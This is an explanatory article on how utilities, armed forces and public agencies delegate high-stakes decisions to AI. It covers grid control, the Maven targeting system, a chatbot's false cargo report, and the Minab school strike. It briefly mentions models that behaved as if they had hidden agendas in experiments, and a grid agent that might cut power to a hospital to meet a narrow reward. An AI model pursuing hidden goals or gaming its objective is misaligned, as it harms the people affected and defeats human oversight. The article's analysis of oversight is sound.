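# Delegating high-stakes decisions to AI in utilities, the military and public services

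## What it means to hand a decision to an AI system

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting the system's output determine, in practice, what happens. Power companies, armed forces and public agencies now do this to varying degrees when deciding which equipment to switch off, which target to strike and which family loses a payment. Usually a person still signs a form, watches a screen or gets a report afterwards, and much of the debate is about whether that person still decides anything.

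Some AI systems in public use are fairly simple statistical models that take in records about a person or a machine and produce a score. Newer ones often build on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues, and can therefore answer questions, summarise files and propose a course of action. The developer then shapes how the model answers and behaves in a stage called post-training. In one common method, people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. According to Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, the vendor sets the model's behaviour in training, the organisation that buys access writes instructions and builds a workflow around it, and the employee types the questions. The organisation and its staff can change their own instructions and questions as often as they like, but they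 cannot change what the vendor fixed in training.

An AI agent can act as well as advise. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. For example, an engineer can ask a language model which switch to open, and an agent with the right access can open it. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's ability, so a very capable agent may have to ask before each step even though a weak one can run unattended. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

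### Fixed rules, advice and delegation

Machines have long acted without human approval. A protective relay on a power line, for example, opens a circuit breaker when the current rises above a set level. The relay applies a fixed rule automatically. The engineers who chose the level made the decision in advance for every case, and anyone who knows the setting can predict what the relay will do.

People in charge delegate a decision to an AI system only when they leave part of it for the system to settle. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a chapter for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, defines delegation as giving a subordinate responsibility for a task, some authority to decide how to perform it, and some resources. Miller argues that a supervisor who hands over no authority saves no work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent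 AI Delegation*, similarly exclude chores simple enough for a subroutine. In their account, delegation also transfers responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the result. The boundary between simple automation and delegation is blurry, because even a fixed rulebook, if it runs to ten thousand lines, can produce results its writers didn't expect.

Delegation also differs, at least on paper, from decision support, in which a system informs or recommends while a person formally decides. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and an institution can automate each stage to a different degree. A support tool might do nearly all the gathering and analysis but leave the choice to a person. Park explains why this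 arrangement tends to break down when institutions use language models. The models deliver a proposed action with a plausible rationale, in a form that suits a busy manager, and at that point support "begins to function as delegated judgement". The same software can be an adviser in one control room and the effective decision-maker in the next, depending on how staff use its output.

### Five degrees of delegation

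Imagine a substation on the edge of a city. It feeds 40,000 homes and a hospital, and one winter evening a transformer there starts to overheat. Disconnecting the substation would protect the transformer, which is slow to replace, and might stop the trouble from spreading through the network. It would also cut everybody off. The engineer in the control room has perhaps ten minutes. An AI system could take part in the decision in any of five degrees:

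1. The system informs. It displays the temperature, the load and an estimate of how soon the transformer will fail. The engineer works out the options and decides.
2. The system recommends. It proposes disconnection, gives reasons and waits. Nothing happens until the engineer approves, an arrangement that specialists call a human *in* the loop.
3. The system acts unless a person vetoes it. It announces that it will open the breakers in two minutes, and does so if the engineer stays silent. Here the human is *on* the loop.
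4. The system acts and reports. The breakers are already open when the message arrives. The engineer can restore the supply, after some delay, and ring the hospital.
5. The system chooses the intermediate aims. Its instruction was only to keep the regional network stable through the evening. It settles on a safety margin, works out that the network must shed load to keep it, picks this substation rather than one that feeds an industrial estate, and disconnects. Nobody had asked it about the substation at all.

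The degrees from recommending to reporting follow Miller's grades of authority fairly closely, though Miller makes finer distinctions. He separates a system that carries out its own plan after approval from one that only suggests a plan and leaves open who will carry it out. He also warns that a person with a veto may not be able to step in quickly enough, and that stepping in may itself destabilise the system. For example, an engineer who cancels the disconnection with five seconds to go may leave the network worse off than if the disconnection had gone ahead or never been started.

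Letting a system choose the intermediate aims is a different kind of handover, which Miller puts on a separate scale called abstraction. A traveller who tells an assistant to get her to Los Angeles by Monday hands over more than one who names the booking site and asks for a non-stop flight. The two scales can combine, so a system might choose its own intermediate aims and still ask permission before it operates a switch. Asking permission may still leave people with limited control. Santoro (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, that once a system sets intermediate objectives, officials still review its outputs, but the real discretion has moved to the objectives and trade-offs built into the design. At the substation, the engineer would see a request to approve one disconnection, but the request might not show that the system had weighed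 the homes against the industrial estate, or how.

Miller's remaining scale is resources, since the system may control one breaker or every breaker in the region. The institution can limit this fairly simply by setting an operating envelope, the limits within which the system may act by itself. The company might rule out any substation that serves a hospital and any power cut to more than 5,000 homes, and let the system act freely otherwise.

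### Formal and real authority

A procedure manual can state which degree applies, but it cannot ensure that staff follow it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but top executives may in fact dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

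Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose among several projects, at least one of them bad enough that neither would pick blindly. The superior studies the options and comes to understand them with probability *E*. The subordinate does so with probability *e*. If the superior understands the options, she picks her favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate does, he proposes *his* favourite, which is worth on average a fraction *α* of *B* to her, and she accepts, because refusing would leave her with nothing and choosing for herself would be a gamble. Her expected payoff, after subtracting the cost *g*(*E*) of studying, is:

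*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · *α* · *B* − *g*(*E*)

An AI system can take the subordinate's place. If the engineer signs every decision but understands only one case in ten, and the system reaches a usable answer in nine out of ten, then the system's proposal determines the outcome in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of all cases.

She need not be lazy to check less. In the model, the value to her of a little more checking is proportional to 1 − *eα*, so it falls as the subordinate becomes better informed and closer to her own preferences. With *α* at 0.9, raising *e* from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts 1 − *eα* from 0.46 to 0.19. A better system gives a sensible supervisor less reason to check, even without psychological effects such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss errors it does not flag.

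Workload has the same effect, since a superior with many subordinates has less attention for each. So does urgency. When a decision must come quickly, Aghion and Tirole's superior makes only a cursory check, or none if she trusts the subordinate enough. In an essay, Hill and Gerras of the US Army War College argue that this will happen in fast, AI-assisted warfare. They expect officers who cannot keep up to approve recommendations in bundles, which would leave people only on the loop while everyone still describes them as in the loop.

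The model also covers systems that act without prior approval. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation when the superior can still reverse the subordinate's decision but loses something by doing so. She will then let a poor decision stand whenever she would lose more than she would gain by reversing it. The engineer who finds the breakers already open will therefore leave some mistaken disconnections in place.

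An engineer who signs whatever the system proposes has only formal authority. The procedure lets her refuse, but she would never do so, however bad the proposal, so the outcome depends entirely on the system. An unbroken record of approvals does not prove that this has happened, because an engineer who studied every case and agreed each time would have the same record. The company could tell the two apart by adding a deliberately bad proposal to the queue and checking whether the engineer rejects it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets out conditions for approval to have substance: the person must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the system or escalate the decision. An engineer with ten minutes to deal with an overheating transformer has little time for any of this.

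Aghion and Tirole's theory of delegation concerns subordinates who want perks and a career, so it may not fully apply to software. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that the vocabulary of delegation applies to AI agents, but treats the idea that they have interests of their own as a separate assumption. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but note that some models have behaved as if they had one in controlled experiments. Even without an agenda, a system can act against its user's wishes because its goal was badly specified or because of the vendor's choices in training. Because of the vendor's role, Park speaks of "stacked delegation", in which the organisation hands judgement to a system whose limits an outside company governs.

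Losing control seems worse when the subordinate is software, because one benefit of delegation disappears. In the original theory, a subordinate who expects to be heard works harder at finding good projects. Software's performance does not depend on morale, so the institution does not have this reason to hold back from overruling it, though it may still gain speed or save labour by letting the system decide.

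### What makes a decision high-stakes

Tomašev and colleagues list features of a task that should determine how freely anyone delegates it. Criticality is how severe the consequences are if the task goes wrong, and reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. They want tighter controls on irreversible acts, such as deleting a database, than on drafting an email. For decisions that bind the public, scale (the number of people the same error affects) and the difficulty of appeal also matter.

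The substation example shows all four. A power cut can kill a patient who depends on equipment at home, and that death can't be undone even if the company restores the supply within hours. The cut affects thousands of households at once, and nobody can lodge an appeal in ten minutes.

A harder case is a minor benefit rule that covers a million households. Say an agency withdraws a supplement of $20 a month when a model estimates, from patchy records, that a household's income has passed a limit. If the model wrongly places 2 per cent of households over the limit, 20,000 lose money they should have had, a total of $400,000 a month. Each loss is small and the agency could repay it, so the decision looks trivial when judged by severity and reversibility, though less so for a household already behind on the rent.

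The harm from errors depends on how many decisions are made and how the errors cluster. A single model makes the same mistake about every similar household, whereas clerks' mistakes vary, so the model's errors may fall repeatedly on people with irregular wages, for instance. Appeals are also a weak safeguard, because most claimants will not contest a $20 loss if doing so means giving up a morning's pay, and the agency may take their silence as a sign that its decisions are accurate.

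The rule therefore counts as a high-stakes decision, though one could object that by this reasoning almost everything a large ministry does counts too. That objection has some merit. Much depends on how errors are corrected, since an agency that spots the pattern in the first month and repays everyone without waiting for appeals has removed most of the harm. How high the stakes are is also a separate question from who decided. If the legislature had set the income line and a computer had only compared declared earnings with it, the same million people would be affected, but by a fixed rule that people made. The agency delegates the decision when it relies on the model's estimate instead.

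### An argument in five steps

Nothing so far involves anyone's values or another country. The larger worry about AI and public decisions combines these matters. The rough version that follows is a reconstruction from several parts of the debate, and no single author puts it in this form.

1. Speed, workload and cost press institutions to delegate high-stakes decisions to AI systems.
2. Human approval often fails to keep real authority with people.
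3. The systems carry values, in the sense of built-in priorities among outcomes.
4. Most states rely on a few foreign suppliers for these systems.
5. So public decisions come to follow values that the public did not choose.

Hill and Gerras provide much of the argument that people face pressure to delegate decisions to AI and that human approval fails as a safeguard, at least in war. Park connects this failure to the vendor's values. The claim that buyers rely on foreign suppliers is a factual claim about markets and needs different evidence.

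The argument has a gap, because a model can have values that make no difference to the decision at hand. A leaning on free speech, for example, will hardly affect its prediction of when a transformer will overheat. The conclusion follows only if the values change what the system recommends or does in the kind of decision that institutions actually delegate. The conclusion also does not strictly depend on foreign suppliers, because a domestic company can build in priorities that no voter approved. But a foreign supplier is further from the reach of the public's own courts and legislature, and another government may pressure it.

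A fair objection to this conclusion is that citizens never chose the private values of the official who used to handle their case either. But the official worked under their law, a superior could overrule or dismiss her, and her prejudices affected only the cases she handled. Whether an institution can place comparable limits on a purchased model depends partly on what it can inspect and change, and partly on whether anyone there is still able to reject the model's recommendations.

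## Electricity, water and other utilities

Utilities automated some high-stakes decisions long before AI. When a tree falls on a power line, a protective relay opens the circuit breaker in a fraction of a second, and the control-room engineer finds out afterwards. The relay operates without her approval because the fault could wreck equipment before she could respond.

Automatic load shedding, in which relays disconnect whole districts to save the rest of the grid, can leave very little time for a decision. The large generators on an alternating-current grid spin in step, and the grid's frequency (50 hertz, or cycles per second, in Europe) reflects their speed. If a power station disconnects, the remaining generators must meet the same demand, and they slow down because the missing energy comes from their rotation. How quickly they slow depends on the inertia constant, *H*, the number of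 seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines alone could supply the grid's full rated power.

Suppose a grid has 30 gigawatts (GW) of generators running and an inertia constant of 3 seconds, and it suddenly loses 2.2 GW, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. With *f* for the normal frequency, Δ*P* for the lost power and *S* for the rated power of the running machines, the frequency at first falls at a rate of:

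*f* · Δ*P* / (2 · *H* · *S*) = 50 × 2.2 / (2 × 3 × 30) ≈ 0.61 Hz per second

The 2 is there because the energy of a spinning mass varies with the square of its speed. A fall of 1 Hz is 2 per cent of the speed, but it releases about 4 per cent of the energy. The machines hold 90 gigawatt-seconds, so that is 3.6 gigawatt-seconds, enough to cover a gap of 2.2 GW for about 1.6 seconds. If nothing else responds, the frequency reaches 49 Hz in that time. (In practice batteries and other generators start to respond sooner and slow the fall.)

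In much of Europe the first load-shedding relays trip at around 49 Hz. If they disconnect 5 per cent of demand, or 1.5 GW, a gap of 0.7 GW remains and the frequency keeps falling at about 0.19 Hz per second. A second later it reaches 48.8 Hz, a second set of relays disconnects another 1.5 GW, and the frequency starts to recover. A tenth of the country has lost power in roughly three seconds. With half the inertia, the frequency would fall the first 1 Hz in only 0.8 seconds. Grids are tending to lose inertia as wind and solar plants, which usually add little of it, replace large spinning generators.

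The need for speed is an argument for automation, but not necessarily for AI, because simple devices already make the fastest decisions. The case for a learned system is stronger when a decision must be made within minutes or hours, as with the overheating transformer and its ten-minute deadline. There may then be too many possibilities for a rulebook to cover and too little time for an engineer to study them.

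### Fixed rules and learned models

A technician can test a load-shedding relay by feeding it an artificial signal and lowering the frequency until the relay trips. If it trips at 49 Hz today, it should do the same next year, and the technician can repeat the test then to confirm it.

Nobody can test a learned model as completely as older automation. The main official guidance on the subject is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the FBI, the National Security Agency and security agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology means the programmable equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, such as pumps and breakers. The agencies distinguish older automation, which follows explicit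 logic, from machine learning, which derives its behaviour from data. A learned model can lose accuracy when conditions drift from its training data, and engineers may be unable to trace why it produced a given output. It may also be too slow for equipment with strict timing requirements.

Language models sometimes fabricate plausible information, and they can produce different answers from the same readings because developers usually build some randomness into them. CISA and its partners conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

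Fixed rules also become outdated. A neighbourhood line might have only consumed power when engineers set its relay, but now have solar panels on half the roofs it serves. Disconnecting it at noon in June may then remove more generation than demand and worsen the shortage, even though the relay trips exactly as it did in the test. A learned model that estimated the flow on each line could choose better which ones to disconnect, so there is a real case for using one. But the company could also install a meter that shows which way power is flowing and add a condition to the rule. The agencies advise owners to consider whether an established tool would do the job before they turn to AI.

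### What AI does now

In most of the uses that utilities describe, AI informs or recommends. Power companies use deep learning to forecast demand and weather, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, and some AI firms now work with them directly, as Google does with Santee Cooper in South Carolina. Formally, a forecast only informs, but it largely determines which power stations operators start. They make that choice a day ahead, because some large plants need many hours to warm up. If the model predicts an evening peak of 28 GW and demand reaches 30 GW, the operator has to find the other 2 GW from reserves or imports, or cut off some customers.

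In maintenance, AI mostly makes recommendations. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data on vegetation, and Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to find potential equipment problems before they affect customers. CISA and its partners advise operators to learn how often such a system raises false alarms and how that compares with the rate of real faults. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 transformers, ten of which will fail this month. Its model catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy ones. The company gets nine true alarms and about 50 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in six is real. That is probably acceptable if each alarm sends out an inspector. If each alarm opened a breaker instead, the same model would cause the company to cut off about 50 districts a month unnecessarily.

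Dispatch means deciding how much each running power station should produce. Grid operators have long used optimisation software to find the cheapest combination that respects the limits of the lines, and in many grids the software automatically sends the resulting instructions to the plants. A learned model can therefore influence dispatch by supplying this software with a forecast or an estimate, without anyone formally handing the model the decision. A legal commentary for power generators on Mondaq (2026) treats it as an open legal question whether a company whose AI-driven decision breaks a reliability standard faces the same penalties as it would for a human decision.

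Market bidding may be the utility task delegated most fully to AI. Generators offer quantities of power at a price, often for periods of an hour or less, and the Mondaq commentary lists bidding among the tasks for which they increasingly use AI. It doesn't describe how much freedom they give the AI. A tool that suggests a price to a trader only makes a recommendation, but a system told to maximise revenue and allowed to submit offers within set price and volume limits chooses its own tactics, which puts it at the highest of the five degrees. The lawyers warn that generators with similar models could end up coordinating unintentionally. For example, two rival systems might each learn that holding back some capacity on tight evenings raises the price, and customers would then pay much as they would under a cartel, without any agreement between the companies. A company can refund an overcharge,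 but if the strategy leaves a plant unavailable during a shortage, the harm may be a power cut, and the company may also face financial penalties.

Water treatment is slower. A treatment plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together and settle, and usually disinfects the water with chlorine. Operators have traditionally chosen the coagulant dose by testing water samples in jars. A learned model can estimate the dose from the water's cloudiness, temperature and acidity. The system can recommend that dose to an operator, who sets the pump, or it can control the pump directly and report what it did. Treated water often spends hours in tanks and pipes before anyone drinks it, so a person can usually approve a change of dose without a dangerous delay. Speed is therefore a weak reason to remove the operator, although a small water company with nobody on shift at night might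 still want to.

Utilities also get learned models built into the equipment they buy. CISA and its partners note that some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models to detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Vendors increasingly build AI into devices too, including models that predict changes in grid frequency. Such a model may act by itself, but only on a narrow task. The greater worry is that a utility could acquire one without deciding to, as a feature of a controller it was buying anyway. The agencies tell buyers to demand details of any embedded AI and to keep the ability to disable it.

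### Pilots and research

Network switching, which means opening and closing breakers to redirect power, is the use closest to the substation example. Most work on AI that would do it unaided is still research. One approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for the results and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. The French grid operator RTE has organised competitions in which such programs run a simulated network. They are appealing because 50 breakers that can each be open or closed allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion, which is too many for an engineer to search through in ten minutes.

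A program trained to control a power grid in a simulator learns any mistakes in the simulator, so good results there may not carry over to the real grid. The company can't train it by trial and error on a live grid, since the errors would cause blackouts. And if the designers reward the program only for keeping power lines below their limits, it may cut power to a hospital to do so.

Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to research, funds tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. This funding doesn't mean the tools are in use, and supporting an operator could mean anything from a better display to a proposed switching plan. The programme also funds AI for interconnection studies, which check whether the grid can safely take a new power station or data centre. Rod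 Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, describes similar work by the Texas grid operator ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Utilities have already moved a little beyond research in this area. National Grid has deployed a system called GridCARE to free up connection capacity for large customers in New York, according to Utility Dive. Planning is a relatively safe place to start because engineers have time to check a study before anyone acts on it.

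### Limits, rollback and manual control

In Finland, the IT company Advania surveyed the market for industrial control networks. The survey found that AI helps to monitor networks, identify problems and plan changes, but has very little independent role in running them, according to the technology site ETN. Timo Lindfors, who heads Advania's network business, knew of no Finnish industrial network in which AI made changes without human approval. His customers want to know what the AI proposes, why, and what the risks are before they either make the change themselves or let the AI carry it out.

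The survey is only weak evidence about utilities because it covers industrial networks in general, Advania has a commercial interest in the subject, and ETN does not give the number of respondents. Lindfors also describes the caution as an early stage. He expects companies to start with tasks whose effects they can contain and to loosen the limits as things go well. That seems sensible, but a company could give a system much more freedom after it performs well over two mild winters, and the system could then fail in the first severe one.

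These limits make up the operating envelope, which works best when it is enforced outside the model. At the substation, for instance, a small fixed program could receive all the AI's commands, look up how many homes and hospitals each would affect, and block any that broke the company's limits. Engineers could test that program almost as thoroughly as a relay, without understanding the model. CISA and its partners recommend safe operating bounds, alternative sensors and thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control. Without alternative sensors, a model and its safety check may both rely on the same broken thermometer.

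The limits set on an AI system can also leave gaps. If the limit is 5,000 homes per power cut, a system could cut off 4,900 homes eight times in an evening, or 39,200 in total, without breaking it. The company would also need to cap the total, and perhaps set a minimum time between cuts.

Lindfors wants an AI system to present a plan for undoing a change (a rollback plan) before making it. Many industrial sites already require a second expert to check a human colleague's change, and he argues that AI needs equivalent control. Rollback works well for a network setting but less well for a power cut on a winter evening, because when the supply returns, every heater in the district starts at once and the load can exceed what it was before the cut. A water company also can't undo a change to the supply for people who have already drunk the water. Lindfors imagines later systems in which monitoring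 detects the damage from one AI's mistake and another AI repairs it. If both AIs came from the same developer, they might share the blind spot that caused the mistake.

Manual fallback means people can run the plant without the AI. People can't take over in the seconds after a power station fails, so the fallback then has to be the old relays. A utility should keep those relays whatever else it installs. For slower decisions, people can take over only if they still know how, and CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills. They also advise utilities to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

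### Guidance and audits

The agencies state that their guidance is voluntary, and they acknowledge that current international standards for AI mostly suit ordinary computing rather than industrial control. They also mention the risk that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government against the buyer's interests.

US states regulate utilities through public utility commissions, which approve prices and oversee service. As of August 2026, according to lawyers writing on Mondaq, none had issued formal guidance on how utilities may use AI in their operations. But operators of the main US grid must follow reliability standards or face substantial penalties, and systems with access to critical grid computers must meet strict rules on access and on documenting changes. The lawyers think those rules may be hard to satisfy when a model changes often or runs with little human oversight. The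 rules may therefore limit delegation more than any AI policy does, even though nobody wrote them with AI in mind. Companies with European operations must also check whether the EU AI Act classes their systems as high-risk.

Arizona moved first, in March 2026, when the state's regulator began to explore AI in the daily operation of plants and distribution systems, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026). The inquiry's title refers to delivering energy and water "More Efficiently and Reliably", so the commission is interested in promoting AI as well as controlling it. EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026) reports that the commission asked electricity, gas and larger water companies how they use AI in planning, forecasting, storm response and buying equipment.

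New York went further in September, when state regulators launched an audit of AI use by electricity, gas and water companies, Robert Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The companies must file a first report within 60 days and then report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). They must list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. The order's definition of AI includes systems that only make predictions, which is useful because decisions can depend heavily on forecasts. The commission plans to compare the companies' procedures with accepted governance frameworks and use the results to decide what regulation it needs. For now, the audit relies on what the companies report about themselves and sets no limit on what an AI system may do.

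In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and the state's consumer counsel asked their regulator for a similar review. They cited statements by the energy companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools (Keller, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, 2026). Tong said that the state's utilities were certainly using AI, but that the public could not find out how widely. In their petition, they ask about outside vendors and the level of human oversight for each system (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). The oversight question is the closest they come to asking how much a utility has delegated.

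## Military intelligence, targeting and weapons

Armed forces can delegate three tasks to a machine. It can assemble the intelligence picture, the account of who and what is where that everyone later in the process relies on. It can choose targets from that picture, or rank them so that the choice follows almost automatically. It can also fire the weapon. In two widely reported errors of 2026, a strike on a school and a near-boarding of a Chinese ship, people gave the orders and the mistake began in the intelligence picture, although public debate about military AI tends to concentrate on firing.

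### From sensor to strike

Militaries call the sequence from noticing something to destroying it a kill chain. Suppose a drone films a truck under some trees. Someone spots the truck in the footage and works out that it is a missile launcher rather than a timber truck. Staff compare the sighting with other evidence, such as radio signals, and record the launcher as a possible target. They judge how much destroying it would help the operation, choose a weapon, estimate who else it might hurt, and ask a lawyer whether the strike would be legal. A commander approves, a crew fires, and analysts study new images to see what the weapon hit.

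The US military now does much of this work in the Maven Smart System, command and targeting software built by the American company Palantir. The software grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained computer-vision models (programs that recognise objects in images) on drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the military introduced those models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Google was the project's first technology partner, but it left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and Palantir replaced it.

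Maven first combines more than 150 data inputs into one display, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The vision models search the images, and in the example they would find and label the truck. Maven then classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages, which are plans for carrying out the attacks, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). At the time of the Iran war, it did some of this with Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon. Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. *Maven Smart System Explained*, from the Indian outlet Republic World, a weaker source, says Claude also assessed the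 effects of strikes afterwards.

Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide whether to strike. Formally, Maven informs and recommends, but it can do so at nearly every stage. The commander may therefore see a target that software has found, ranked, matched with a weapon and justified in law. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a site on military affairs, warns that such a workflow can determine which options a commander sees.

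Ranking targets also involves policy judgment. The commentary explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. It gives the example of an enemy commander whom forces could lawfully kill, but who is secretly discussing a ceasefire. Someone has to weigh the benefit of killing him against the loss of the talks. If a model ranks him near the top of a list of a thousand names and nobody reconsiders whether to strike him, the model has made that decision, perhaps without any information about the talks.

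### The false report about a Chinese ship

A system that only contributes intelligence can still greatly affect what happens. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Shabibi, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack on it. The detection was no evidence of who was in the vehicle. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

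In the ship case, the software also supplied the interpretation. CNN first reported the story in September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes events from that spring, during the war with Iran. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells the CNN account in detail.

The US special operations headquarters for the Pacific provided intelligence about the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report.

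The military began preparing an interception. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the interception, but one of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

CNN's account relies on four unnamed people, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to its questions. The claim that the incident nearly caused a war is one person's judgement. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, so the distinction may matter less than it seems.

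The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because a chatbot's answer seems less in need of checking once it is in the standard format. Officers are used to trusting reports in that format, and the answer looks like the work of an analyst who has already checked it. Nobody had given a machine any authority over the boarding, but the AI's mistake determined what the military did until the last-minute check.

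Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, points out that bad intelligence officers failed to ask where their data came from long before AI. She told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, that AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources. Keating also notes that CNN's report doesn't explain how officials found the error, so it is hard to know whether a routine safeguard caught it or somebody happened to be suspicious. US officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before commanders act on it, and one source said there had been other such incidents.

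### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that their forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help, and about 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a commentary by Brian Hudson (2026), cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

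On the first day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. O'Connor gives 156 dead, and Military Times, relying on UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168.

The best-established cause is an outdated record. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the main US intelligence database still listed the site as military. Commercial satellite images show that the walls and entrances separating the school from the base were in place by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. A Reuters investigation found that the school also had its own website. Anyone can check the images, so this part of the account doesn't depend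 on anonymous officials.

Most of the remaining details come from officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They said that one analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, unless the staff's images were older than reported or too poor to show a playground.

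AI's role is less certain. According to the officials, staff entered the site into Maven with its old military label, along with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. The administration wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which left less time to check each target. Some people at US Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

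These accounts leave unclear whether software or a person ranked the school highly, what the later reviewers saw on their screens, and whether anyone looked at a recent picture. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly stresses that the published reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

Former military officials told Semafor that humans, rather than AI, were at fault because humans maintained the outdated data. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He said the targeting profession had declined over two decades, so that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

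They are right about the database, which would also have misled a planner using a paper map. But if the officials' account is accurate, some staff also assumed that Maven would catch such errors and left the checking to it, although nobody had assigned it that task. No procedure manual would have recorded this delegation.

A human check would have helped only if it used independent evidence. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets have outdated labels. A reviewer who compares each recommendation with the database will approve all ten, however careful she is, because Maven took the labels from the same database. To catch the errors, she needs a new satellite image, a web search or a colleague who knows the town. The Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams did this kind of work, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of several of them by roughly 90 per cent. Central Command's team went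 from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, and the officials were unsure whether a review would have caught the mistake.

The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings. Its investigation began in March, and officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported, again from unnamed sources, that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. On 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had yet to release the findings.

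### Changes to Maven

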